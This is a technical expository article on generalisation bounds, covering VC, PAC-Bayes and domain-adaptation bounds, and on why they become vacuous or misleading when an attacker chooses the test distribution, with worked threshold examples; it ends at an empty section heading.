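# Generalisation bounds when an attacker chooses the test distribution

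## What does a generalisation bound promise, and on what conditions?

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits a trained model's error on data it did not see in training. Such theorems hold with high probability over the training sample, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. Vapnik and Chervonenkis laid the groundwork in 1971, Valiant gave the field its standard framework in 1984, and most results since then have assumed that new data come from the same source as the training data. That assumption is shaky for a spam filter, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. Makers of malware scanners and chatbots have the same problem. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bound as a certificate of good performance on new data, provided that its assumptions are valid. An attacker who picks the test data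 can make those assumptions false.

### From a sample to unseen data

A learner receives a training sample S of n examples, each an input with its correct label, and picks a predictor h, which assigns a label to every input. Let P be the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn, and Q the one from which the test examples are drawn. Write err(h, S) for the share of training examples that h mislabels, err(h, P) for the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from P, and err(h, Q) for the same probability under Q. The learner can compute only err(h, S). Classical theory assumes that Q equals P and bounds the gap between err(h, P) and err(h, S).

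The i.i.d. assumption justifies the step from S to P. Under this assumption, the examples are independent and identically distributed, so each comes from P and none influences another. If a predictor h is fixed before anyone looks at the data, each training example is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability err(h, P). Future examples from P share the same bias, so the sample is informative about them. Because the tosses are independent, lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel, whereas sixty thousand copies of one photograph would be no more informative than a single copy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that err(h, P) exceeds err(h, S) by more than s is at most exp(−2ns²). With n = 60,000 and 95% confidence, s is about 0.005.

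*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains that this calculation fails when the predictor is chosen using the same sample. A learner who searches many predictors for one that fits the sample will tend to find one that fits it by luck. To account for this, we can require the inequality to hold for all M candidates at once and add up their chances of failure. This bounds the gap by √(ln(M/δ) / 2n), where δ is the total chance of failure accepted and the ln M term comes from allowing a choice among M candidates. In Alquier's example, the best of 100 classifiers has an error of 0.26 on 1,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.062, so the error on P is at most 0.322.

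Most useful classes of predictors are infinite, and there ln M is no help. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead. The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Consider thresholds on a line, where each classifier calls everything from some point t upwards positive. There are infinitely many, and between them they can give any single point either label. But no threshold can call the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so d = 1. For a class with finite d, Hellström and colleagues give the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every h in the class satisfies

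|err(h, P) − err(h, S)| ≤ √( C (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant that depends on neither the class nor P. Roughly, the class can bend itself to fit about d of the examples, and the remaining n − d still give a fair estimate. If some classifier in the class makes no errors at all, the gap shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* contain a version with explicit constants. Combined with a standard limit on the number of labellings, it bounds the gap by √((8/n)(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))). For n = 60,000, d = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.33. With the same n and δ, it exceeds 1 once d reaches about 1,370.

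### The PAC-Bayes bound

A VC bound must hold for every predictor in the class, including those no sensible algorithm would return. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which go back to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and McAllester in 1998, depend on what the learner returns. The learner returns a probability distribution ρ over predictors, called the posterior, and draws a predictor at random from ρ for each prediction. The analyst compares ρ with a prior π, another distribution over the same predictors. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, the analyst must choose π before seeing the training data, but ρ can be any distribution and need not come from Bayes' rule.

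Guedj (2026), in *On generalisation and learning*, gives McAllester's bound in its usual modern form. For any prior π and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

err(ρ, P) ≤ err(ρ, S) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

Here err(ρ, P) and err(ρ, S) are the average errors of predictors drawn from ρ, measured on P and on the training sample respectively. KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over predictors h drawn from ρ. It is zero when ρ equals π and grows as ρ puts more weight on predictors to which π gives little. If π spreads its weight evenly over M predictors and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, KL(ρ‖π) is ln M, the same value as before. δ is, in Guedj's gloss, the probability of being misled by the training set, and not the share of test inputs on which the model may fail.

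The proof is short, and it shows where P comes in. For any single predictor h and any positive number λ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of exp(λ(err(h, P) − err(h, S))) over random samples to exp(λ²/8n). The limit survives averaging over predictors drawn from π, because π does not depend on the sample. A change of measure then carries the result from π to ρ: for any function φ of the predictor, the average of φ under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under π. Markov's inequality finally turns a statement about averages into one that holds with probability 1 − δ:

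err(ρ, P) ≤ err(ρ, S) + λ/8n + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The best λ would give √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), but it depends on ρ, which isn't known in advance. McAllester's form has no λ to choose, but it has an extra 2√n inside the logarithm, which makes the bound looser. According to *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), Maurer proved this term in 2004 for samples of at least eight. The proof uses P only at the start, where it relies on a fixed predictor's training error being equal, on average, to its error on P.

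Suppose n = 60,000, KL(ρ‖π) = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. Then 2√n/δ is about 9,800 and its logarithm is about 9.2. Adding 5,000 and dividing by 120,000 gives 0.0417, and the square root of that is 0.204. A predictor with a training error of 0.03 therefore has an error of at most about 0.23 on P, with 95% confidence. The KL term accounts for nearly all of the bound on the gap between training error and error on P, so the bound is still about 0.20 when δ is one in a million.

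These magnitudes are realistic. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 471,000 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They then searched for a broad distribution over weights around the trained network that still classified well. This distribution, the posterior, had a training error of 0.028 and a KL of 5,144. The square-root formula would put its error below about 0.24, and a tighter variant gave 0.161. The error on held-out images was about 0.03, so the tighter bound was loose by a factor of about five. The result was still striking at the time because earlier bounds for such networks had guaranteed nothing.

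### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees only what is true of any model, such as an error of at most 1. Alquier illustrates this with a small network whose 1,000,100 weights can each be only +1 or −1. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula for finite classes limits the error to about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula does not give that.) A million images would lower the limit to 0.59, which is still worse than the error rate from tossing a coin. VC bounds are no better for networks of realistic size. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. For the digit network, the best known upper limit on the VC dimension was 26 million, against 55,000 examples.

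McAllester's bound becomes vacuous once KL(ρ‖π) approaches 2n. Dziugaite and Roy showed this by training a network on randomly assigned labels. The network fitted them almost perfectly, the KL rose to 201,131, and the bound came out at 1.352. A vacuous bound is correct here, because the network's error on new data was 0.5, no better than chance. The KL term can also be infinite. Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, note that this happens whenever ρ gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has zero probability under π. This is the case for a single trained network and a bell-shaped prior over weights, which is one reason the digit result concerns a randomised network.

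The quality of the bound depends heavily on the prior π. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) proved in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most bounds in the literature, a tight guarantee is possible only if π already gives enough weight to predictors with low error. Researchers often get such a prior by training it on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues found that the resulting guarantee is usually close to the one obtained by training on that part alone and using the rest as a test set. A held-out test set also gives a valid bound under the same i.i.d. condition, so a benchmark score, too, measures performance on the distribution P.

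### What the KL term compares

KL(ρ‖π) compares two distributions over predictors and does not involve test data. Many papers use P for the prior and Q for the posterior, so the term becomes KL(Q‖P), as in *Bound to Disagree* (2026). A newcomer could easily mistake this for a distance between test and training data.

For example, let π put all its weight on one classifier fixed in advance, and let ρ equal π. The KL term is then zero, and for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 the gap is below 0.01, which is about as tight as these bounds get. Suppose the classifier errs on 3% of examples from P, and let Q consist of exactly those examples. The error on Q is 100%, even though n, δ and KL(ρ‖π) are unchanged. The theorem still holds because it bounds err(ρ, P), not the error on Q.

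*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) starts from a milder version of the problem, in which a spam filter works well for one user and badly for another. Its bounds keep the KL term over predictors and add a separate measure of how much the two data distributions differ. Theorists have also loosened the i.i.d. assumption in ways that do not help with shift. Alquier describes bounds for time series, where neighbouring examples depend on each other, and for independent examples that each come from a different distribution. In the second case, the guarantee is about the average error over those same distributions. Applying either kind of bound to data from elsewhere still requires a link between that data and the sample.

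### Who moves when

How hard it is to supply that link depends on what the person or process choosing Q has already seen. For example, suppose inputs under P are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are positive. The learner sees 1,000 examples and puts its threshold midway between the highest negative and the lowest positive one. On average the threshold misses 0.5 by 0.0005, which is also the learner's average error on P. There are four orders of moves to consider.

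1. Nature fixes Q in advance, with no regard to the learner. Say the inputs now fall evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The sliver between 0.5 and the learned threshold is five times as likely to come up, and the average error rises to 0.0025.
2. An attacker chooses Q knowing the algorithm and P, but not the sample. The best plan is to put every test input a hair above 0.5. In about half of all possible samples the threshold lands above those inputs, so the expected error is one half. Without a look at the sample, no Q does better.
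3. An attacker sees the trained model and then chooses the inputs. Any point between 0.5 and the actual threshold will do, and the error is 1.
4. An attacker reacts round by round. Even without access to the model's internals, the attacker can submit a point just above 0.5 and, if the answer is correct, one just below. One of the two almost always fails. If the defender adds the failure to the training data and refits, the attacker moves closer to 0.5 and tries again.

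A standard bound covers only the case in which the test distribution Q naturally equals the training distribution P. Once Q differs from P, the bound covers none of the four cases, even though the learner's error on P is still small when the first attack begins.

The order of moves also determines what form a better theorem must take. Nature and the attacker who knows only the algorithm both choose Q before the sample is drawn, so a theorem that holds "for every Q in some class, with probability 1 − δ over the sample" would cover both. An attacker who has seen the model can fit Q to the sample, so the theorem must hold "with probability 1 − δ over the sample, for every Q in the class at once", which is a stronger claim. A bound needs the same strengthening when the predictor is chosen after looking at the data instead of fixed in advance, and in both cases the bound has to be loosened to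 get it.

Dziugaite and Roy's randomised network draws new weights from a distribution ρ for every prediction, so an attacker who knows ρ but not the next draw can only target inputs on which predictors from ρ do badly on average. If the defender instead draws weights once and deploys the resulting network, an attacker who obtains it can target the inputs which that network gets wrong. A bound on the average over ρ guarantees much less about that one network.

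The attacker who reacts round by round also violates the bound's assumptions about the training data. After the first refit, the training data include inputs that the attacker chose in response to an earlier model. Those examples are not independent of one another and do not come from P, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them as it stands. The defender therefore cannot rely on the standard bound even for the refitted model's error on P.

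## What do existing bounds guarantee when the data shift naturally?

Data often shift without an attacker, as when a hospital deploys a model that another hospital trained, or a spam filter moves from one user's mailbox to another's. The test distribution Q then does not depend on the learner. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. In its unsupervised form, the learner has a labelled sample S from P and an unlabelled sample from Q, and the goal is to bound err(h, Q).

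An obvious way to bound the error on Q is to add a distance between P and Q to err(h, P). In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) first try the L1 distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. The resulting bound is valid as long as the correct labels stay the same, but no one can estimate the L1 distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also depends on every possible set of inputs, including sets so irregular that no classifier the learner considers could err on exactly those inputs.

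### The three-part bound

Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences that matter to the class of classifiers from which the learner picks. Write dis(h, h′, P) for the probability that two classifiers h and h′ disagree on an input from P. The discrepancy between P and Q is

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in the class of |dis(h, h′, P) − dis(h, h′, Q)|.

The name comes from Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, who extended the idea to regression and other losses. The bound also needs the joint error λ, the smallest sum err(h, P) + err(h, Q) that any single classifier in the class achieves. (This λ has nothing to do with the tuning parameter in the proof of McAllester's bound.)

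Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Then, for every h in the class,

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h*, Q) + dis(h, h*, Q)
≤ err(h*, Q) + dis(h, h*, P) + disc(P, Q)
≤ err(h*, Q) + err(h, P) + err(h*, P) + disc(P, Q)
= err(h, P) + disc(P, Q) + λ.

The first line holds because, whenever h errs, either h* errs too or the two disagree. The second line moves from Q to P by adding the discrepancy. The third line holds because two classifiers that disagree on an input cannot both be right. A VC bound can then replace err(h, P) with the training error err(h, S) plus a correction for sample size.

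The bound can be loose even when nothing shifts. Suppose that Q equals P, that a random 10% of labels are wrong, and that h is the best classifier in the class, with an error of 0.1. The discrepancy is zero but λ is 0.2, so the bound is 0.3. Mansour and colleagues avoid this by comparing h with the best classifiers for each distribution, g_P and g_Q:

err(h, Q) ≤ err(g_Q, Q) + dis(h, g_P, P) + dis(g_P, g_Q, P) + disc(P, Q).

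In the noisy example, this gives 0.1, the true error. But the learner can't find g_Q without test labels, so this version also contains terms that the learner has to guess.

### Thresholds on a line

The threshold example from the previous section shows how large the terms can be. Under P, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and those at or above 0.5 are positive. Suppose that under Q, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1, and only those at or above 0.54 are positive. The learner has set its threshold at 0.51.

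- The error on P is 0.01, because h mislabels the inputs between 0.5 and 0.51.
- Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so the discrepancy is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to an interval. The interval from 0 to 0.2 has probability 0.2 under P and zero under Q, and no interval has a larger gap. The discrepancy is 0.2.
- A threshold at 0.54 makes no errors on Q and errs on 4% of inputs from P. Every other threshold has a larger sum, so λ is 0.04.

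The bound is 0.01 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.25. That is nearly seven times the true error on Q, which is 0.0375, but the bound is not vacuous.

The bound does much worse on the natural shift from the previous section, where the labels stay the same and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. There λ is zero, and the average error is 0.0005 on P and 0.0025 on Q. But thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 disagree on a fifth of the inputs from P and on all of those from Q, so the discrepancy is 0.8 and the bound is roughly the same. The discrepancy depends on the pair of thresholds whose disagreement rates differ most between P and Q, even though a learner with 1,000 examples from P would almost never return a threshold near 0.4 or 0.6.

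### What the learner can measure

The learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues suggest labelling each input with the distribution it came from and training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The more accurate the best such classifier is, the larger the estimate. For thresholds, the search is for an interval that contains many test inputs and few training inputs, or the reverse. For richer classes, the exact search is usually computationally intractable.

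The estimate also needs a correction for sample size. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where d is the VC dimension. With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.085 for thresholds (d = 1) and already 0.79 for d = 100.

λ cannot be determined from unlabelled data, however much the learner has. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related fact in two lines, and the same construction works here. Suppose P and Q have the same inputs and every label under P is negative. The labels under Q could be all negative or all positive, and the learner would see the same data in either case. If the class contains the classifier that always answers "negative", λ is 0 in the first case. In the second, a classifier that answers "positive" on a share p of inputs errs on p of P and 1 −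 p of Q, so λ is 1. The learner therefore has to assume that λ is small, typically because the same rule seems to govern both sets of labels.

A few labels from the test distribution help a good deal. When a new user has marked some messages as spam, the learner can minimise a weighted average of the errors on the training and test samples, with weight α on the test sample. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this weighted error differs from err(h, Q) by at most (1 − α)(disc(P, Q) + λ), apart from sampling error. A larger α reduces this bound but makes the learner rely more on the test sample, which is smaller.

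### Averages in place of the worst pair

PAC-Bayes offers a way round the worst pair, because the analyst can average over pairs of predictors (or "voters") drawn from ρ. Let dis(ρ, P) be the probability that two independent draws from ρ disagree on an input from P, and let both(ρ, P) be the probability that both mislabel it. With only two possible labels, two voters disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The expected number of wrong answers from two voters is therefore dis(ρ, P) + 2·both(ρ, P). It is also 2·err(ρ, P), so

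err(ρ, P) = ½ dis(ρ, P) + both(ρ, P).

The same identity holds for Q. Subtracting one from the other gives the average-disagreement bound of Germain and colleagues:

err(ρ, Q) ≤ err(ρ, P) + ½ |dis(ρ, Q) − dis(ρ, P)| + λ_ρ, where λ_ρ = |both(ρ, Q) − both(ρ, P)|.

The gap in disagreement never exceeds the discrepancy, and the learner can estimate it by drawing pairs of voters. For the shift to inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, with ρ spread evenly over thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51, the average error is 0.005 on P and 0.025 on Q. Adding half the gap in disagreement (0.0133) and λ_ρ (0.0067) to the error on P gives a bound of 0.025, which equals the error on Q, while the three-part bound gives 0.805.

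The last term, λ_ρ, is again the problem, because the learner needs test labels to compute it. It also changes with ρ, whereas λ depends only on the class and the two distributions. A learner who chooses ρ to shrink the measurable terms may therefore raise λ_ρ without noticing. Germain and colleagues assume that λ_ρ is small and leave it out of their training objective.

To compute the bound from n labelled examples from P and n inputs from Q, one has to pay for the use of samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

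err(ρ, Q) ≤ ω′ err(ρ, S) + ½ a′ G + (ω′/ω + a′/a)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(3/δ))/n + λ_ρ + ½(a′ − 1).

Here G is the gap in disagreement between the two samples, ω and a are positive numbers that the analyst fixes in advance, ω′ = ω/(1 − e^(−ω)) and a′ = 2a/(1 − e^(−2a)). The shift from P to Q affects the bound only through G and λ_ρ.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, had already found a way to do without λ_ρ. They start from err(ρ, Q) = ½ dis(ρ, Q) + both(ρ, Q). The first term needs no labels. For the second, they reweight the corresponding quantity under P, which gives the density-ratio bound:

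err(ρ, Q) ≤ ½ dis(ρ, Q) + β_q · both(ρ, P)^(1 − 1/q) + η.

The divergence β_q is the q-th root of the average, over examples (x, y) from P, of (Q(x, y)/P(x, y))^q. As q goes to infinity, β_q becomes β_∞, the largest ratio between the two densities, and the exponent on both(ρ, P) becomes 1. The paper allows any q above zero, but the proof uses Hölder's inequality, which requires q > 1. The term η covers examples that Q produces but P never does. It equals their total probability under Q multiplied by the largest error that any classifier in the class has on them.

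For inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, Q is five times as dense as P, so β_∞ is 5 and η is zero. With the same ρ as before, the bound is 0.0167 + 5 × 0.00167 = 0.025, which is again exact. With q = 2 instead of q = ∞, the bound rises to 0.108.

Because the ratio is defined on labelled examples, a familiar input with a new label also counts as outside the support. In the first threshold example, inputs between 0.5 and 0.54 are positive under P and negative under Q. They make up 5% of Q, and some threshold misclassifies them all, so η is 0.05. The learner's choice of ρ affects neither β_q nor η, but the learner cannot estimate them from unlabelled data without a further assumption about the labels.

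### Importance weighting

The usual assumption is covariate shift, under which the correct label of each input stays the same. The ratio then reduces to w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which the learner can estimate from unlabelled inputs. If P also covers every input that Q can produce, the learner can use importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's error by w(x). The average weighted error over P then equals err(h, Q), with no λ or discrepancy term.

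The cost is that fewer examples count. When the test inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, training inputs in that range get weight 5 and all others get weight 0, so about 200 of the 1,000 examples do all the work. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, put this into a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes requires losses between 0 and 1, so they divide the weighted errors by the largest weight β_∞, apply the standard bound, and multiply back. For any fixed γ between 0 and 1,

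err(ρ, Q) ≤ (1/γ) err_w(ρ, S) + β_∞ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n),

where err_w is the weighted training error. The density ratio thus multiplies the KL term. Dziugaite and Roy's digit network had a KL of 5,144 and 55,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, the last term is then at least 0.19 times β_∞, whatever the value of γ. A shift with a density ratio of 11 would push it above 2.

If the ratio has no upper limit, this bound gives no guarantee. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the average squared weight under P can replace the largest weight, provided that the average is finite. For example, suppose P is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and Q has the same centre and standard deviation 1.2. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, but the average squared weight is only 1.11. If Q's standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the average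 squared weight is infinite, and the second bound gives no guarantee either.

Importance weighting also requires the learner to know what Q looks like. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) considers a model that a hospital trained on its own patients and wants to use across a country. National data may record income and education for everyone but offer only averages and variances for other variables. The bound weights patients by the recorded variables and takes the worst case over other variables that affect who attends the hospital, such as disability status. It requires that a patient's presence in the training data depend only on these two groups of variables, and that every kind of patient in the country have some chance of appearing there.

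Reweighting can do harm when the shift is not a covariate shift. Mansour and colleagues propose reweighting the training sample to minimise its discrepancy from the test inputs. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that this can raise λ by an arbitrary amount. Suppose that 1% of the training inputs and all the test inputs lie in some region B, where inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, but the correct labels have all flipped from negative in training to positive at test time. For a rich enough class, the discrepancy is 0.99 and λ is 0.01. Putting all the weight on the training inputs in B lowers the discrepancy to 0 and raises λ to 1. The bound is useless in both cases, but before the reweighting the learner could see from the large discrepancy that something was wrong.

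### How tight the bounds are on images

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 domain adaptation bounds. Even under covariate shift with full overlap, 22 contain a term that the learner cannot estimate. None of the papers that proposed them had calculated the whole bound on data.

They then tested four PAC-Bayes bounds on neural networks: the average-disagreement bound, the density-ratio bound, their importance-weighted bound and one that uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under P and Q, over a set of smooth functions. The analyst picks this set by choosing a measure of similarity between inputs. The MMD is easy to estimate from unlabelled data, but it limits the change in error only if a function of this kind describes how the model's error varies with the input.

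Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks so that covariate shift held and the density ratio was about 11. One mixed ordinary handwritten digits with digits on coloured backgrounds, in different proportions for training and testing. The other mixed chest X-rays from two collections. All four bounds were vacuous with ordinary priors, even though the importance-weighted bound was given the exact weights. Some became informative once they trained the prior π on part of the training data. The average-disagreement bound was then the tightest, but only because they supplied test labels to compute λ_ρ. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight and needed no test labels. The density-ratio bound was generally looser than both, because it multiplies the source error by the largest weight everywhere, even on inputs that are rare under Q.

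These conditions were favourable. A hospital that doesn't know the weights would have to estimate them, and no statistical test on unlabelled data can confirm that covariate shift holds.

### Shift multiaccuracy

Researchers are still improving the three-part bound. Stavropoulos's paper removes the training error from it. Instead of asking h to fit the training labels, Stavropoulos compares h with every classifier f in the class. The shift multiaccuracy error is

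SMAE(h) = max over f in the class of [dis(h, f, Q) − err(f, P)].

It is small if h disagrees with each f on the test inputs hardly more often than f errs on the training distribution. In particular, h has to stay close to any classifier that does well on P. The learner can estimate both quantities, the first from unlabelled test inputs and the second from labelled training data. Taking f to be h*, the classifier that achieves λ, gives

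err(h, Q) ≤ err(h*, Q) + dis(h, h*, Q) ≤ err(h*, Q) + err(h*, P) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h).

In the first threshold example, SMAE(h) is 0.1125, attained at the threshold f = 1. The bound is therefore about 0.15, compared with 0.25 from the three-part bound. For test inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the bound is about 0.40 instead of 0.80.

To see how small the new error can be in general, replace Q with P in its definition. The result is the multiaccuracy error, a quantity from research on algorithmic fairness. Known algorithms can push it below any chosen ε, given a method for finding near-optimal classifiers in the class, though they may return a randomised classifier. Moving from P to Q then adds at most a discrepancy in which one classifier of each pair is always h. Stavropoulos thus obtains

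err(h, Q) ≤ λ + disc_h(P, Q) + ε,

where disc_h is that restricted discrepancy. In the example with 10% label noise and no shift, the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The joint error λ is still there, and the learner still cannot estimate it.

### Deciding whether to update a model

Some systems adjust a trained model while it is in use, with the help of the unlabelled inputs they receive. This is test-time adaptation, and it can make a model worse. Ariq and colleagues therefore bound the difference in error between the updated model ρ and a baseline h₀ that the analyst fixed beforehand:

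err(ρ, Q) − err(h₀, Q) ≤ U + B · MMD(P, Q) + 2a + ν.

U, which contains the KL term, is a PAC-Bayes upper bound on the same difference under P. B measures how sharply the difference in error varies from input to input, and a is the error from approximating that variation with a smooth function. The term ν accounts for changes in the labels, so the analyst must assume a value for it or collect test labels. If the right-hand side is negative, the update is an improvement with high probability. Otherwise, the system keeps the baseline.

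The MMD measures the size of a shift but not whether the shift favours the update. Ariq and colleagues derive a second version that takes this direction into account. In an artificial problem with two possible inputs, an update raised the error on P by 0.576 and lowered it on Q by the same amount. The directional version certified this update in all 1,000 repetitions, and the MMD version in none. In a control experiment, neither version certified a harmful update.

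On real data the method was safe but of little use. For records of forest cover from different areas, it rejected every update, including some that would have raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points. A direct check with 10,000 labelled test examples found a few updates that would have lowered the error, each by less than a point. For image classifiers, the assumptions of the theorem did not hold, and the calculated bound was vacuous anyway because one term alone averaged 45.9 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes independent samples from a fixed P and a fixed Q, so it does not extend to a stream of inputs whose distribution keeps changing.

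## Why do these bounds fail when an attacker chooses the shift?

The bounds for natural shift hold for every test distribution Q, including one that an attacker picks. But each bound grows with the size of the shift, and an unrestricted attacker can make the shift as large as possible, which makes the bounds vacuous. The defender also can't rely on a shift measured on past test data, because the attacker can choose a new Q afterwards.

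### One mistake, repeated

In the threshold example, a learner that puts its threshold at 0.51 instead of 0.5 errs on 1% of inputs from P. An attacker who submits 0.505 every time raises the error to 100%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that this works against any classifier that makes a mistake somewhere, because the attacker can submit a single misclassified input repeatedly.

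If the learner's error on P is 1%, an attacker who can only try inputs from P will need 100 attempts on average to find a mistake. If the error were one in a million, the search would take a million attempts on average. A lower error on P makes the search longer, but it does not limit the damage once the attacker has found a mistake. The attacker also has to know the correct answer to recognise a mistake, but usually does. Spammers, for example, know that their messages are spam.

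Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they took one image that a classifier had misread and made 3,000 near-copies, each with the brightness of a single pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256. They then tested SelectiveNet, a neural network that can refuse to classify an input. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 0.81% on a test set in which half the letters were capitals, which were absent from the training data. On the attacker's test set it was 76.78%, though half of that set was ordinary letters, so the figure presumably covers only the attacked half. SelectiveNet refused 24% of the inputs in the attacker's test set, only slightly more than the 21% it refused among ordinary letters. Its rule for refusing comes from the training data alone, so the rule can't adjust when thousands of near-identical inputs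 arrive together.

### What happens to each term

The attacker now spreads the test inputs evenly between 0.5 and 0.51 without changing any labels, so the learner errs on every test input. The bounds from the previous section then give the following results.

- In the three-part bound, the interval from 0.5 to 0.51 has probability 1 under Q and 0.01 under P, so the discrepancy is 0.99. A threshold at 0.5 makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0. The bound is 0.01 + 0.99 + 0 = 1.
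- Q is 100 times as dense as P on that interval. When labels stay the same, err(h, Q) is at most β_∞ · err(h, P), an inequality that Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states in terms of the inverse ratio. Here it gives 100 × 0.01 = 1.
- For shift multiaccuracy, a threshold at 0.5 disagrees with h on every test input and makes no errors on P. SMAE(h) is therefore 1, and so is the bound.
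- In the average-disagreement bound, let ρ put all its weight on the learned threshold. Two voters then never disagree, whatever Q is, and λ_ρ absorbs the whole attack. The bound is 0.01 + 0 + 0.99 = 1.

All four bounds equal the true error, so none is loose. The defender can detect a large discrepancy, density ratio or SMAE from unlabelled test inputs, but detecting a large λ_ρ requires test labels. A defender who assumes that λ_ρ is small would calculate a bound of 0.01 while the model fails on every input.

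An attacker who chooses only test inputs that the model gets wrong has to make Q at least 1/err(h, P) times as dense as P somewhere. For a model with 3% error, about that of Dziugaite and Roy's digit network, this density ratio is at least 33. With that network's KL and sample size, the KL term of the importance-weighted bound would exceed 6. If the attacker repeats a single input from a continuous range, the ratio is infinite.

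In this example λ stayed at zero because a threshold fits the labels perfectly. Real rules have exceptions, and an attacker can look for them. Suppose inputs between 0.90 and 0.91 are negative, while everything else above 0.5 is positive. The best threshold misclassifies only 1% of P, and without a shift λ is 0.02. If the attacker submits only the exceptions, only thresholds at 0.91 or higher classify them all correctly, and these misclassify at least 40% of P. λ rises to 0.40 and the three-part bound to 1.40. Since λ depends on Q, an attacker who chooses Q also chooses λ, and the defender cannot calculate it without labels for the attacker's inputs.

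An attacker can also submit inputs that P never produces. Goldwasser and colleagues mention spammers who lay a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image to get it past a filter. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because it does not constrain the labels of inputs that never occur in training. The density-ratio bound puts such inputs into the term η, which can reach 1. Importance weighting does not apply to them, because there are no training examples of them to reweight. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such gaps in coverage are typical of modern problems with high-dimensional inputs.

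### An estimate that is out of date

A defender might estimate the discrepancy from last month's test inputs, find it small and conclude that the model is safe. The guarantee for that estimate, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, set out in detail, assumes a sample drawn independently from the same Q whose error is at stake. If the attacker switches from Q_old to Q_new, the defender knows only that

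disc(P, Q_new) ≤ disc(P, Q_old) + disc(Q_old, Q_new),

and the last term can be as large as 1. This failure is more dangerous than a vacuous bound. A defender with a vacuous bound at least knows that there is no guarantee, whereas the outdated estimate is a small, reassuring number about the wrong distribution.

The problem persists even if P covers every test input and the shift stays the same size. Redko and colleagues describe a result that uses three inputs in a row, labelled positive, negative and positive, each with probability 1/3 under P. The learner's classifier must make a single cut and give one label to each side, so it can get any two neighbours right but never all three. Suppose last month's test inputs were the first and second, in equal shares. The learner cuts between them and makes no errors. This month the attacker submits the second and third, and the error is 1/2. In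 both months the discrepancy from P is 1/3 and Q is at most 1.5 times as dense as P. More labelled training data would not help, because the learner already has all three labels and the data would not show which two inputs will come up.

The defender can avoid this by measuring the shift after the attacker has committed to the test inputs, but doing so delays the answers.

### Two impossibility theorems

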